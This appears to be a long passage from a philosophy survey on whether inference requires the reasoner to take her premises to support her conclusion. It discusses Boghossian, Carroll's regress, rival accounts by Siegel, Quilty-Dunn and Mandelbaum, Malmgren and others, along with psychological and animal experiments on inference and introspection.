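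But we don't hold toddlers or dogs responsible for their actions either, and as Smithies says, they still act for reasons, so it is hard to see why they can't also believe for reasons. If it was the neighbour's door that opened, the toddler has lost her reason for thinking that her father is home, just as the woman lost her reason for her belief about the streets when the rain turned out to be a garden hose. Boghossian can reserve "inference" for responsible adults and older children, since he says he is picking out the notion that matters to epistemology, but he would still need to explain what the toddler is doing.

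### Following a rule

In 2012 Boghossian proposed that to take the premises to support the conclusion is to apply a rule of reasoning that one accepts. In the rain case the rule is *modus ponens*, which permits the step from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" to "*q*". The regress then threatens again, because following a rule seems to require reasoning that the rule requires a certain step in certain circumstances, that these are the circumstances, and so that one should take the step. Boghossian responded by treating rule-following as a basic notion that philosophers cannot analyse further. This blocks the regress only because he no longer tries to explain how a rule guides anyone.

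John Broome agrees that inferring is following a rule, and he offers an analysis of rule-following. As Hlobil explains it in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, a person follows a rule when she acts on a disposition both to behave in a certain way and for that behaviour to seem right to her, relative to the rule. A disposition needs no inference to trigger it, just as a fragile glass needs none to break. The woman is disposed to believe that the streets are wet when she believes the premises, and for this to seem right to her. According to Broome, we may treat that disposition as an implicit taking, even if she never consciously believes that her premises support her conclusion.

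Hlobil doubts that it is enough for the step to seem right to the reasoner. The Müller-Lyer lines seem unequal even to people who know they are equal, and there is nothing irrational about that. But it would be irrational to draw a conclusion while judging the step to it to be bad. If Broome's "seeming right" is like the look of the lines, it doesn't explain that irrationality. If he means that the reasoner believes the step is right, he has to answer Carroll's regress after all.

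### Seeing how a conclusion follows

Chudnoff begins with an experience familiar to anyone who has studied mathematics. Suppose a class wants to know how many groups of three it can choose from ten people. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick three people in order. This counts each group six times, once for each order of its members, so there are 720 ÷ 6 = 120 groups. The textbook then gives the general formula for the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*, which is *n*! / ((*n* − *r*)! *r*!), where *n*! means *n* multiplied by every whole number below it down to 1. One student can't see how the formula follows but writes it down anyway. Another notices that dividing 10! by 7! cancels every factor from 7 down and leaves 10 × 9 × 8, and now she sees why the formula is correct, an experience Chudnoff calls an *inferential seeming*.

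Chudnoff thinks the student's seeming must push her towards inferring the formula, as well as present the premises as supporting it. If she only had an intuition that the premises support the formula, and responded by agreeing with it, she would acquire the belief that they support it, which is Carroll's C. Chudnoff compares the seeming to a guest who asks the host to turn down the air conditioning by saying "I am freezing." The seeming presents the formula as following from the premises, and by doing so directs her to infer it from those premises alone. When she complies, she adds nothing to the premises, so the regress does not start.

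This comparison is ingenious, but it fails at the crucial point. On a standard account, the host *infers* that his guest wants the air conditioning turned down, but if the student had to infer what her seeming directed her to do, she would face the Tortoise's regress again. Chudnoff recognises this and offers a different comparison. An equilateral triangle on its own points in no particular direction, but in a row of others it looks as if it points along the row. He suggests that an intuition of support may similarly get its direction from the thoughts around it, such as the student's acceptance of the premises and her interest in the answer. He admits that he can't yet say which surrounding thoughts are needed, and he allows that people may make some inferences automatically, with no seeming at all. His proposal shows how an inference could satisfy the Taking Condition, but not that every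 inference does.

### A feeling about the step

Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, looks for something simpler than a belief or an intuition. Psychologists have found that people have feelings about how well their own minds are working. In one type of experiment, participants judge whether most of the dots in a moving cloud are going left or right, then report how confident they are. Their confidence is a rough guide to their accuracy. People also have feelings of certainty about their memories, which they use to decide whether to act on them.

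Shea suggests that a similar feeling, which he calls a *feeling of reliability*, accompanies steps in reasoning. He invites the reader to compare two arguments about cards:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

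Both arguments are valid, but most people find that the one about the green card goes more smoothly. Shea thinks it also feels more reliable, and that experience shapes such feelings. Many students starting a logic course happily reason from "if *p* then *q*" and "*q*" to "*p*", but grow wary of this inference with practice.

On Shea's account, thinking the premises triggers both a tendency to draw the conclusion and a feeling about the step. A strong feeling encourages the reasoner to go on, and a weak one makes her more likely to stop and check. The feeling isn't a premise, so she needs no further inference to use it, and she doesn't have to justify it. It is good enough if it roughly matches how reliable the step is. Since the feeling requires no concept of support or reliability, toddlers and dogs could have it too.

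The evidence for this is indirect. The reasoning experiments that Shea cites measured people's confidence in their conclusions, which also depends on how plausible the conclusion is and how easily it came to mind. Valid steps do seem to raise confidence, as one would expect if people also had a feeling about the step. It is also doubtful that the feeling is a taking in Boghossian's sense. Shea says the premises themselves activate the tendency to conclude and the feeling only adjusts its strength, so the reasoner does not draw the conclusion because of the feeling in the way Boghossian requires. Shea takes no position on whether the feeling is part of what makes a step an inference.

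### Taking as part of believing or acting

Kietzmann proposes that the taking is an aspect of the inferred belief, not a separate state. On this view, believing something already involves taking it to be true and taking oneself to believe it. When someone holds a belief on account of an inference, believing it also involves taking her reasons to support it. So the woman does not first note that the rain supports her conclusion and then use this to reach her belief about the streets, and Carroll's regress does not start.

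If a reasoner's taking her premises to support the conclusion is an aspect of believing the conclusion, it can hardly have caused that belief, at least if causes must be distinct from their effects. It is then hard to explain how she could believe the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it. Kietzmann could say that the taking explains the belief without causing it, as a thing's nature explains what it is. But that gives up Boghossian's view that taking the premises to support the conclusion moves the reasoner to believe it.

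The most recent defence is *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency* (Peacocke 2026), which treats deduction as a mental action and accepts that the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Peacocke thinks philosophers have overlooked two relations, one between the contents of thoughts and the other between mental actions, and that a thinker makes a deductive inference when these are properly coordinated. He distinguishes his account from Broome's and Wright's. It covers the rain inference, which is a deduction, but not the detective's reasoning from fingerprints. The account escapes Wright's dilemma only if a thinker can achieve this coordination without first inferring that her step is a good one.

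### Whether inference needs a taking at all

Wright draws a simpler lesson from the regress. Anyone who wants to stop it must allow that at some point a thinker moves properly from one state to another without taking the move to be a good one. He asks why an ordinary inference should not be such a move. He proposes that inferring a conclusion is just accepting it for the reason that one accepts the premises. If someone wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge, her desire and belief fully explain why she goes to the kitchen. We needn't add that she considered them a good reason to go.

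One might object that she must at least accept a rule telling her to do what will satisfy her desires. Wright replies that if someone regularly failed to act on her supposed desires, we would lose our grounds for saying she had them, so she would not be a person who had desires but disobeyed the rule. He thinks that basic rules of inference are related to belief in the same way. This works less well for bad reasoning. Some people regularly argue that if it rained, the streets are wet, and it didn't rain, so the streets are not wet. They are inferring, but nobody has to reason like this to have beliefs. Wright admits that he can't say what makes it an inference, because he has no account of what it is to do something for a reason. His proposal gives the right answer about the coffee case only if we already understand what it is for one belief to be someone's reason for another.

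Boghossian's argument from agency is that reasoning is something we do with an aim, and that people who act with an aim have some view of how to achieve it. McHugh and Way agree that inference is active and has an aim, but not that the Taking Condition follows. Suppose the woman could infer only if she believed inferring would lead her to the truth about the streets. She would first have to reason that she wants the truth, that inferring from the rain will give it to her, and so that she should infer. But this practical reasoning is also something she does with an aim, so it would need earlier reasoning of its own. Inference must therefore have its aim in some way that doesn't depend on such beliefs. McHugh and Way leave open what that way is, so they have weakened Boghossian's argument without replacing it.

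Smithies argues from what people know in cases like this one. You have planned a bike ride for tomorrow with a friend who you know always cancels in the rain. You hear that rain is forecast and conclude at once that the ride is off, without calling your friend's habits to mind. You now know that the ride is off. You wouldn't know this if your belief about your friend were only a guess, so your knowledge depends on that belief. Boghossian could deny that you know the ride is off, but that is hard to accept. He has also suggested that in such cases your background beliefs may merely cause an intuition that the conclusion is true. Smithies objects that this doesn't explain why those beliefs must themselves be knowledge for you to know the conclusion.

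The remaining option is a tacit taking, but it brings Boghossian's two main replies into conflict. He stops the ingress regress by saying that takings come from intuitions, which are conscious experiences, but he makes room for quick inferences by saying that their takings are not conscious. Smithies points out that merely being disposed to have an intuition does not justify a belief, though actually having one might. Perhaps the reasoner had the intuition long ago, and her general taking has since become tacit, like the rules for the phone. But she would still have to apply that general taking to the case in front of her, which raises Wright's dilemma again.

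### "But the premises do not support it"

It would be very strange for the woman to say, "It rained, so the streets are wet; but the fact that it rained does not support the conclusion that they are wet." Hlobil thinks this strangeness makes the Taking Condition attractive. When we try to imagine someone who infers without taking her premises to support her conclusion, we end up imagining someone who could reasonably say such a thing, and nobody could. The strangeness is also puzzling, because an inference is not a statement, and it is unclear how it can clash with a judgement the way two contradictory statements do. Hlobil holds that any theory of inference must explain this. He argues that Boghossian and Wright fail to do so, because it is just as strange to follow a rule that one thinks incorrect, or to act for a reason that one thinks bad, and neither of them explains why. Hlobil does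 not offer an explanation himself.

A defender of the Taking Condition can explain the strangeness by saying that the woman contradicts herself, because she believes that the rain supports her conclusion and then denies it. McHugh and Way think that we can explain it without assuming that she has this belief. Suppose someone infers from her horoscope that she will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. She is reasoning badly by her own standards, which is irrational whether or not she also has contradictory beliefs. They compare her with someone who says, "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is." This is just as strange, yet believing something can't require a further belief that one has a reason for it, because that belief would require another, and so on forever.

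Boghossian observes that nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, and he explains this by saying that nobody can directly take the axioms to support the theorem. McHugh and Way respond similarly that this second inability also needs explaining, and that whatever explains it, such as a limit on how irrational people can be, may also explain why the inference is impossible, without any appeal to taking.

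The strangeness of the woman's remark seems to show that a reasoner must not deny that her premises support her conclusion, and that she is in some sense committed to their supporting it. McHugh and Way accept this much. This requirement is weaker than Boghossian's, and the toddler at the door can meet it because she has no opinion about whether her premises support her conclusion.

### What there would be to find by looking inward

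Suppose the woman looks inward just after concluding that the streets are wet. If she reasoned at grade 2.0, she could find the thought that her premises support her conclusion as easily as any other conscious thought. At grade 1.5 the taking is tacit, so she has no such thought to notice at the time. If asked, she could probably say that her premises support her conclusion, as the owner of the phone can recall a rule. But she might equally have worked that out in response to the question.

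The disposition Broome describes is not one of her conscious thoughts either. She can go over the step again and notice that it seems right, but so could the man who dreads slipping, since he also sees that the premises support the conclusion.

Chudnoff's seemings are much better candidates, because he thinks we can introspect them. Yet a person can have one without inferring anything. A student may see how the formula follows but be interrupted before she draws the conclusion. And if some inferences happen on autopilot, a reasoner who finds no seeming may still have inferred. Shea's feeling would be harder to introspect, because people mostly notice it only by contrast with cases where it is missing. It also feels the same whichever form of inference produces it, so a reasoner could learn from it that a step felt safe but not which premises she used. A weak feeling would not show that she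 had failed to infer, since Shea allows that people sometimes make inferences that feel insecure. He thinks this may even be true of one version of the depressive, who does infer that the world is full of suffering, though it doesn't seem to him to follow.

If Kietzmann is right, the woman would become aware that she takes her premises to support her belief about the streets by considering what she believes and why. She should not expect to find the taking alongside that belief. If deduction is a mental action, as Peacocke holds, she might know that she is deducing in something like the way she knows that she is raising her arm. But one thought can also cause another without her doing anything, and she would need to be able to tell this apart from deducing.

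## The view that inference needs no awareness

A man waiting in line at a post office listens to the clerk and another customer discuss the cost of sending a package, recent changes in the postal service and which stamps are popular. The clerk strikes him as kind. He is responding to her words and tone, her open and friendly manner, her expression and how she treats the packages, but he could not say what about her makes him think she is kind, or state any general rule that links such features to kindness. Siegel argues that the man has inferred that the clerk is kind, although he does not know what he inferred it from.

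Siegel's main reason is that the man's conclusion depends on what he noticed as a conclusion depends on its premises. If the clerk handles packages carefully only out of habit, her care is a poor reason to think she is kind, and his belief is worse because it rests on that care. Siegel assumes that the man does not simply see the clerk's kindness, though Audi might suggest that he does. If he did, he would only be accepting how things already looked to him.

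The man might know that the clerk has a friendly manner but not that it led him to think her kind, or he might not know that he registered her manner at all. Siegel illustrates both possibilities with someone who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza but wants no more after one, and concludes that the pizza is yucky. The eater is responding partly to the salt and the grease. He is also responding, without consciously thinking of them, to moral arguments against eating meat and to pepperoni's association with an enemy who loves it. He would be less inclined to think the pizza yucky if the next bites were less salty, the grease turned out to be glare from the lights, his enemy had given up pepperoni and the moral arguments no longer moved him.

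### Whether a hidden taking would help

A defender of the Taking Condition could reply that the man in the post office does take the clerk's features to support his conclusion, but doesn't know it. Siegel considers two versions of this reply. In the first, he thinks that *something or other* about the clerk shows that she is kind. People do say that someone struck them as kind although they can't say why. But this vague thought did not lead him to his conclusion. He has it because he is responding to her voice, face and other features, and that response already explains why he thinks she is kind.

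In the second version, he takes those particular features to support his conclusion, but no amount of reflection could make him aware of doing so. This hidden taking is at least specific enough to produce the conclusion. Siegel objects that it is hard to say what the taking adds. We already know that he responds to the features, and if we add a taking, we also have to stop Carroll's regress.

This objection works only if we can understand responding without appealing to a taking. Siegel doubts that anyone can define responding in other psychological terms, so she explains it by contrast. Suppose someone searches three rooms for her passport and then comes to believe that it is nowhere in the house. She may have concluded this from her search, or the belief may simply have arisen afterwards without being a response to the search. Someone else thinks "sixteen people fit in this room" and then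 "sixteen days till the next full moon", because the two sentences have the same rhythm. A third person sees that it is getting dark and remembers she needs lightbulbs, because she associates darkness with light. She is responding to the concept of darkness, not to the information that it is dark outside, and any other thought about darkness might have had the same effect.

Siegel's pelican example is closer to the coffee case. A birdwatcher believes there are pelicans nearby, so she keeps a lookout, sees one, and believes she is seeing a pelican. Her first belief helped cause the second, but only by directing her eyes. She would have formed the second belief anyway if she had happened to look that way.

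These contrasts are useful, but they make the pizza a doubtful example. The enemy's fondness for pepperoni seems to put the man off it by association, much as darkness brings lightbulbs to mind. Siegel would say that the man is responding irrationally to a fact about his enemy. To decide between these descriptions, we need a more exact account of how inference differs from association.

### Rules built into the mind

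Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, offer such an account. They want to describe inference as psychologists might, leaving aside whether it justifies anyone's beliefs. Their basic notion is a *bare inferential transition*. A move from one mental state to another is of this type when it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are sentence-like. A sentence has a right way of dividing into parts, so that "bananas are often yellow" contains "bananas" but not "nas a". A picture has no such division, because any piece of a picture of a banana still depicts some piece of the scene.
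2. The thinker's mind has a rule built into it. The first state fits the "if" part of the rule because of how its parts are arranged, and the second state fits the "then" part for the same reason.
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the move.

Suppose one of the rules is "if X is an AN, then X is an N", where A stands for an adjective and N for a noun. If someone thinks Bertha is a brown cow, her thought has the structure the rule requires, with "brown" as A and "cow" as N, so her mind produces the thought that Bertha is a cow. It would do the same with a red bicycle, since the rule applies whatever the words are about. The rule in the rain inference is *modus ponens*.

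A rule is built in when thoughts that fit its first part lead to thoughts that fit its second part, other things being equal. The thinker doesn't have to believe the rule or represent it, so she never has to add it to her premises and Carroll's regress does not start. "Other things being equal" allows for breakdowns such as a failure of memory. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine someone who usually follows *modus ponens* but, when struck on the head at the right moment, moves from the premises to the thought that Bob Dylan is Jesus. The blow caused this move, so the move is not an inference and does not show that the person lacks the rule.

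Some inferences seem to depend on meaning rather than structure, such as the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured". People can't be following a rule that allows every step from "X is Y" to "X is Z", or they would conclude everything about everything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that someone who infers that apples are coloured also uses the thought that if something is red, it is coloured, which makes the step an instance of *modus ponens*. On their view, someone who doesn't use that thought has only associated red with colour, even if the step feels like an inference because she once reasoned it out.

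A *rich* inferential transition is a bare one that the thinker is also disposed to endorse. A logician might argue herself into rejecting *modus ponens*. When she thinks that apples are red and that red things are coloured, her mind would still produce the thought that apples are coloured. She would accept the premises and the conclusion but not endorse the step between them. Most people would endorse it, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain as a disposition to think "apples are red, *therefore* they are coloured". They call this an explicit form of taking, though it need not be conscious. It is weaker than what Boghossian wants, because the built-in rule would have produced the conclusion without it.

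Some experimental evidence supports bare transitions. Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" for two and a half seconds, then flashed *p* for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. This made *q* easier for them to process, but flashing *q* did not make *p* easier. If people had merely associated *p* with *q*, we would expect the effect to run in both directions, since associations usually do. A built-in *modus ponens* would produce the one-way effect. But the experiment shows only that people processed the conclusion more easily, not that they came to believe it.

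The account has more trouble with bad reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat a mistaken inference as a breakdown in which something interferes with the rules. But a move that depends on interference fails their third condition, so it is not a bare inferential transition. They can allow that some built-in rules are bad. The rule about Bertha, for example, would take someone from "this is a toy cow" to "this is a cow". This accounts for people who share a systematic error, but probably not for the person who concludes from the rain that the buses are on strike. She seems to be reasoning, but she is unlikely to have a rule for that step.

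### Reasons or retraining

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe a practical difference between inference and association. Suppose you learn that bananas are really red and that everyone has been playing a prank on you. You will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Now suppose that a psychology experiment has led you to associate the thought that Donald Trump is the American president with the thought that the sun will one day explode. Knowing that the two are unrelated won't break the link. To break it, you would need to have each thought repeatedly without the other, which psychologists call *extinction*, or go through some other form of retraining.

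The same two thoughts can be linked by inference or by mere association. Someone who eats a banana every morning, and thinks about breakfast every evening, may come to associate the thought of having a banana the next day with the thought of having something yellow. The link began because the first thought is a good reason for the second. But once the association exists, the first thought brings the second to mind whether or not it is still a good reason. If she learned that, because of a prank, the next day's banana would not be yellow, the word "yellow" would still come to mind when she thought of breakfast, although she would no longer believe that she would have something yellow. Before she learned of the prank, she would have found by introspection the same two thoughts, in the same order, as someone who had inferred the second from the first.

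We can apply the test to Boghossian's depressive. Siegel points out that Boghossian's description leaves open what happens between the man's thought about fun and his thought about suffering. The man may think his own enjoyment is unusual and conclude from this that most people are suffering. If so, evidence that plenty of other people are enjoying themselves should make him less likely to move from the first thought to the second. If the evidence convinces him and the gloomy thought still follows whenever he has fun, he is associating the two thoughts.

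The test has a third possible result, because neither reasons nor retraining will change some links. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mention innate aversions to certain tastes, which were among the earliest evidence against the theory that all learning is association. So a link that survives retraining is not necessarily an inference. And if reasons fail to change a link, it may still be an inference, since a stubborn person may refuse to believe the evidence. The test works best when the person accepts the new evidence and we can see whether the conclusion changes.

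### Apes and hidden food

The test does not require anyone to describe their reasoning, so psychologists can use versions of it on animals. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, discusses an experiment by the psychologist Josep Call. An ape sees two empty cups. A screen then hides them, and the ape sees the experimenter put food behind the screen but not which cup it goes into. The experimenter removes the screen, shows the ape that one cup is empty, and lets it choose. Many apes immediately choose the other cup. They seem to reason that the food is in one of the two cups and isn't in the empty one, so it is in the other. Psychologists in this field regard success on the first trial as a sign of inference, because associations build up gradually.

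Melis wants to keep the Taking Condition because he worries that without it, inference would be something that merely happens to a reasoner. He proposes that an animal can take its premises to support a conclusion unreflectively, without any thought about support. His proposal has two parts. The first is that the animal, viewed from outside, must have dispositions that serve to keep its picture of the world accurate and coherent. He adapts an example from Errol Lord to show what this excludes. Sam hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so Barcelona's win is an excellent reason for his conclusion. But Sam hates Real Madrid and would have concluded the same thing from almost any news, so it is an accident that his premise supports his conclusion. A genuine reasoner would not draw the conclusion unless the premises reasonably supported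 it, and would give it up after losing a premise if nothing else supported it.

Melis suggests that, from the animal's point of view, taking consists in a feeling that the step is right, of the kind Shea describes. He supports this with experiments in which people and other animals learn to press one symbol for a dense pattern of dots and another for a sparse one. They get a reward for a right answer and a delay for a wrong one. When the experimenters add a third symbol that skips the trial without penalty, the subjects choose it mainly when the pattern is hard to classify. A feeling of uncertainty would explain this without requiring thoughts about their own minds. However, these subjects are classifying patterns, not drawing conclusions from premises. The claim that apes have such feelings about the step from one cup to the other is a conjecture, though not an unreasonable one.

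The apes also raise a problem for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. Melis notes that an ape might solve Call's task by updating something like a mental picture or map of where the food is, without using anything that works like the words "or" and "not". Since pictures are not sentence-like, this would not be a bare inferential transition. But the ape would be relying on what it had seen, and would choose differently if it had seen the other cup empty. The philosopher Cameron Buckner's rival account, on which the simplest inferences are flexible judgements of similarity, fits such cases better. If he is right, an animal can infer without a mental language or rules of logic. One would then have to distinguish judgements of similarity from associations by their flexibility, which comes in degrees.

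### Beliefs whose grounds the believer cannot tell

Human adults also reach conclusions that do not fit the rules of logic neatly. Malmgren describes three of them:

- Bertrand reads a story of a type made famous by the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which a man called Smith has a justified belief that is true only by luck. He judges that Smith doesn't know the thing he believes.
- Peggy's field assistant describes the markings and wingspan of a bird in flight. Peggy judges that it was a goat-eating nutcracker.
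- Zinar is cooking when Elif says "ez birçî me", which is Kurmanji for "I'm hungry". He comes to believe that she said she is hungry, or that she would like him to invite her to dinner.

All three judge with little or no conscious reflection. They can tell by introspection only a small part of how they reached their judgements and what makes those judgements reasonable. Peggy can mention the assistant's description, but she can't say how it led her to that species. Still, the judgements seem justified.

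To find out whether a belief like Peggy's is inferential, Malmgren looks at what would happen if her other beliefs were different. Let *q* be Peggy's belief that the bird met her assistant's description, and *p* her belief that it was a goat-eating nutcracker. The test has two halves:

- If Peggy were not justified in believing *q*, she would not be justified in believing *p*.
- It is not true that if she were not justified in believing *p*, she would not be justified in believing *q*.

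Both seem right. If Peggy found out her assistant had been making things up, she would have no grounds for naming the species. But if she learned that another species has exactly the same markings, she could doubt that the bird was a nutcracker and still trust the description. Malmgren also applies the test to the beliefs themselves: Peggy would not have believed *p* without believing *q*, but the reverse does not hold. Bertrand and Zinar also pass the test.

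The test can give a positive result where there is no inference. Malmgren would not have written her paper if there had been no oxygen on Earth, and there would have been oxygen without the paper, but the oxygen only made the writing possible and does not explain it. One belief might similarly make another possible without being a reason for it. The test can also miss a real inference. If a second assistant had been standing by with the same description, Peggy would have believed in the nutcracker even without the first assistant's report, although that report was her reason. Malmgren therefore uses the test only as a first check, then asks whether the one belief explains the other and whether there is a good argument from one to the other.

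The difficulty lies in the argument. To get from the description to the species, Peggy would need a premise such as "whatever resembles the typical goat-eating nutcracker more than any other typical bird, in the features that matter most, is a goat-eating nutcracker." She may never have thought about typical birds or which features matter most, so she can hardly have a justified belief about them. On the usual view, though, a reasoner must already be justified in believing all her premises. Malmgren concludes that this requirement is too strict. She proposes that Peggy's mind stores the missing information in a state that Peggy cannot reach by reflection, but that helps produce her belief and interacts with many of her other beliefs.

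Peggy could not have told us what information she is relying on, but we can work it out roughly by considering many variations of the case. If she hears of a bird with the same markings the next day, she ought to name the same species, but perhaps not if a relevant detail is different.

### Where unconscious inference stops

If stored information that Peggy cannot access can contribute to an inference, how far from awareness can inference occur? In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) distinguished beliefs from *subdoxastic* states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. For example, most speakers of a language can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical. Their minds presumably store information about grammar that makes this possible, yet they cannot state the rules.

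He found two differences between such states and beliefs. People can normally become conscious of what they believe, and their beliefs are *inferentially integrated*, which means that almost any belief can combine with others to yield almost any further belief. Suppose a woman's language system stores a certain rule of grammar, and she comes to believe that if this rule is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though a linguist who *believed* the rule probably would. The stored rule helps the woman judge sentences, but it can combine with almost none of her beliefs to yield new ones.

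Stich was arguing against Gilbert Harman, who traced inference back to the stimulation of the retina. Harman also held that only beliefs can enter into inferences, so he treated retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich thought it more sensible to give up the principle that inference only relates beliefs. Whether early vision involves inference is then an empirical question about how closely its workings resemble ordinary reasoning. But even if they resemble it closely, early vision would remain largely isolated from what the person believes.

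A state can have one of Stich's two features without the other, and Malmgren's proposal depends on this. The information that Peggy uses is as inaccessible as a rule of grammar, but unlike the rule, it is integrated with her beliefs. Integration seems a better test than accessibility of what a *person* inferred. In one experiment that Stich describes, Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found the girl in the retouched photograph more attractive but could not say why. Some state in them had registered the size of her pupils. Yet a man who also believed that her earlobes had been enlarged would not have combined that belief with this state to conclude that several of her features were larger. So there is little reason to say that he inferred her attractiveness from her pupils. The man in the post office is different if, when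 he hears that the manager orders the staff to smile, he becomes less sure that the clerk is kind.

In *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, Laukaityte and Colombo count as inference any rationally evaluable transition from representations to a further representation, in the context of information that matters to the organism. On this definition, parts of brains, simple organisms and perhaps some artificial systems can infer. They answer the objection that this confuses inference with merely causal, associative processes by saying that there is no sharp division, only a continuum with conscious reasoning in language at one end. That may be true, and it suits biologists who speak of cells inferring things about their surroundings. But they judge how rational a transition is partly by its speed, economy and usefulness to the organism, and a well-trained association can do well on all of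 these. Their definition is therefore too broad to settle whether the woman inferred that the streets were wet or was merely caused to think so.

### Whether inference becomes too cheap

The main objection to Siegel is that she makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the man in the post office does not know what he is responding to, or that it supports his conclusion, then the clerk's manner seems merely to have caused his belief, and we could hardly hold him responsible for it.

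Siegel replies that the objection assumes that either the thinker represents the support or one state blindly causes another. She thinks a person can also acknowledge the support simply by responding as he does. Similarly, someone may walk away from a conversation rightly indignant without being able to say what was offensive about it. People can also find a joke funny without knowing why, and the joke may or may not deserve their amusement. Such emotional responses can be intelligent even when the person cannot explain them.

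She also argues that we criticise a bad inference differently from a mere failure to infer. In a virtual-reality experiment by Triesch and colleagues, people moved tall yellow blocks off a conveyor belt. Sometimes a block shrank after being picked up, and many people put it with the tall blocks anyway, even though they were looking straight at it. On Siegel's reading, they did not respond to the change at all. Someone who sees a block turn blue and responds by concluding that it is yellow also ignores good evidence, but he has responded badly to it as well. He can have this extra fault whether or not he could describe what he did.

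This shows that we can assess an unaware inference, unlike digestion, as good or bad. It is less clear that the person is responsible for it, since we can also assess a thermometer as accurate or inaccurate. But the man in the post office, unlike the thermometer, has some control over what happens next. He can ask himself whether he is being fair, watch the clerk for longer, and change his mind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have a similar view of what people control. They doubt that anyone could attend to "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" without distraction and decide not to conclude that *q*, so they deny that the step itself is an intentional act. People do decide what to think about and how much attention to give it. If responsibility depends on that kind of control, people are no less responsible for unaware inferences than the woman is for the rain inference, which she could not have refused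 to draw either.

Siegel, however, distinguishes a response to information from a mere effect of it without defining the difference. We can therefore use her account to identify inferences only if we can already recognise a response, and the man himself often can't. To know whether the clerk's manner affected him as information or by association, perhaps because she sounds like a favourite aunt, he would have to know exactly what Siegel says he may not know.

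### Changing the premises

If people can infer without being aware of it, the best evidence that they have done so is how their conclusions change when something else changes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite research in which people who went through a painful initiation to join a group valued it more highly than people who joined without one. If the initiates had only associated the group with the pain, they should have liked it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that the initiates reason unconsciously that they would be stupid to suffer for a poor group, that they are not stupid, and so that the group must be good. Glass found that the effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, as one would expect if "I am not stupid" was a premise, although nobody had reported using it.

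An experimenter can apply this method to an infant, an ape or a language model without relying on self-reports. It also distinguishes the man who dreads slipping from the woman who reasons from the rain, which introspection may not be able to do. If the experimenter tells them both that the noise on the roof was a garden hose, the woman gives up her conclusion, but the man keeps his because he still dreads slipping.

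The person can also test her own belief this way, by asking herself whether she would still hold it without the rain. But she is then predicting the result of an experiment, and her prediction may be wrong. Even a real experiment can mislead her if she has a second reason to fall back on. If a neighbour had also told her that the streets were wet, she would have kept her belief after hearing about the hose, even though she had inferred it from the rain. To detect that inference, someone would have to discredit the neighbour as well.

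## Whether awareness of reasons shows what produced a conclusion

When the woman in the rain asks herself whether she would still think the streets were wet without the rain, she is only predicting how she would respond to a change. She might hope to learn more by looking back at the step she has just taken. She could find that her premises were in her mind before she reached her conclusion, that they seemed to support it, and that they produced it.

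Only the last of these distinguishes inference from mere causation. The man who dreads slipping could find the first three by introspection, even though it is his dread that convinces him. Even production is not quite enough for inference, since the depressive's thought about fun produces his thought about suffering without serving as a premise for it. But someone who cannot tell whether her premises produced her conclusion can hardly tell whether they produced it in the right way.

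### Two people with the same thoughts

The man who dreads slipping may feel his dread, so we need a case without such a clue. Ruth and Carl are reading job applications. Each notices that one applicant has changed jobs four times in five years. Each thinks that anyone who changes jobs that often is a bad risk, feels that this settles the matter, and concludes that the applicant is a bad risk.

Ruth drew her conclusion from the record, and would have changed her mind if the dates had turned out to be misprinted. Carl turned against the applicant when he saw her surname, which she shares with a boy who bullied him at school. He has forgotten the boy and felt nothing when he read the name, but from then on he was going to conclude she was a bad risk. If she had held one job for twenty years, he would have thought anyone who stays put that long is a bad risk.

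In *Explanatory vs. Defensive reasons* on the Brains Blog, Siegel distinguishes the inputs to an inference from factors that regulate which inferences a person makes. If the surname had only made Carl quicker to hold the job changes against the applicant, he would still have inferred his conclusion from them, though less fairly than Ruth did. In the case as described, the surname produced his conclusion without any contribution from the feeling of support.

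The two cases suggest an argument that introspection cannot show whether one has inferred:

1. Ruth and Carl have the same conscious thoughts and feelings, in the same order.
2. People with the same conscious thoughts and feelings will, if they look inward, get the same answer about how they reached their conclusions.
3. Ruth inferred her conclusion from the applicant's record, and Carl did not.
4. So Ruth and Carl will get the same answer by looking inward, although only Ruth inferred.
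5. If Ruth would have got the same answer without having inferred, then looking inward cannot give her knowledge that she inferred.
6. So Ruth cannot know by introspection that she inferred her conclusion.

The argument allows that both of them are perfectly right about what they thought, when they thought it and how convincing they found it.

Several philosophers are committed to rejecting one of the premises. Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, treats inferring as a kind of consciousness, so he would deny premise 1, that Ruth and Carl are conscious of the same things. Jenkins (2018), in *How inference isn't "blind"*, holds that anyone who consciously infers thereby knows that she is inferring. He could reject premise 2, because Ruth might have this knowledge and Carl lack it, even if their steps felt alike. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, defend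 an account on which Carl also inferred his conclusion and premise 3 is therefore false.

Premise 5 looks weaker than any of these. A dreaming man may be sure that he is awake, but it does not follow that people who are awake can never tell that they are. Similarly, Carl's mistake about himself does not show that Ruth lacks knowledge. Her impression that she inferred her conclusion may be knowledge because, unlike his, it comes from a real inference.

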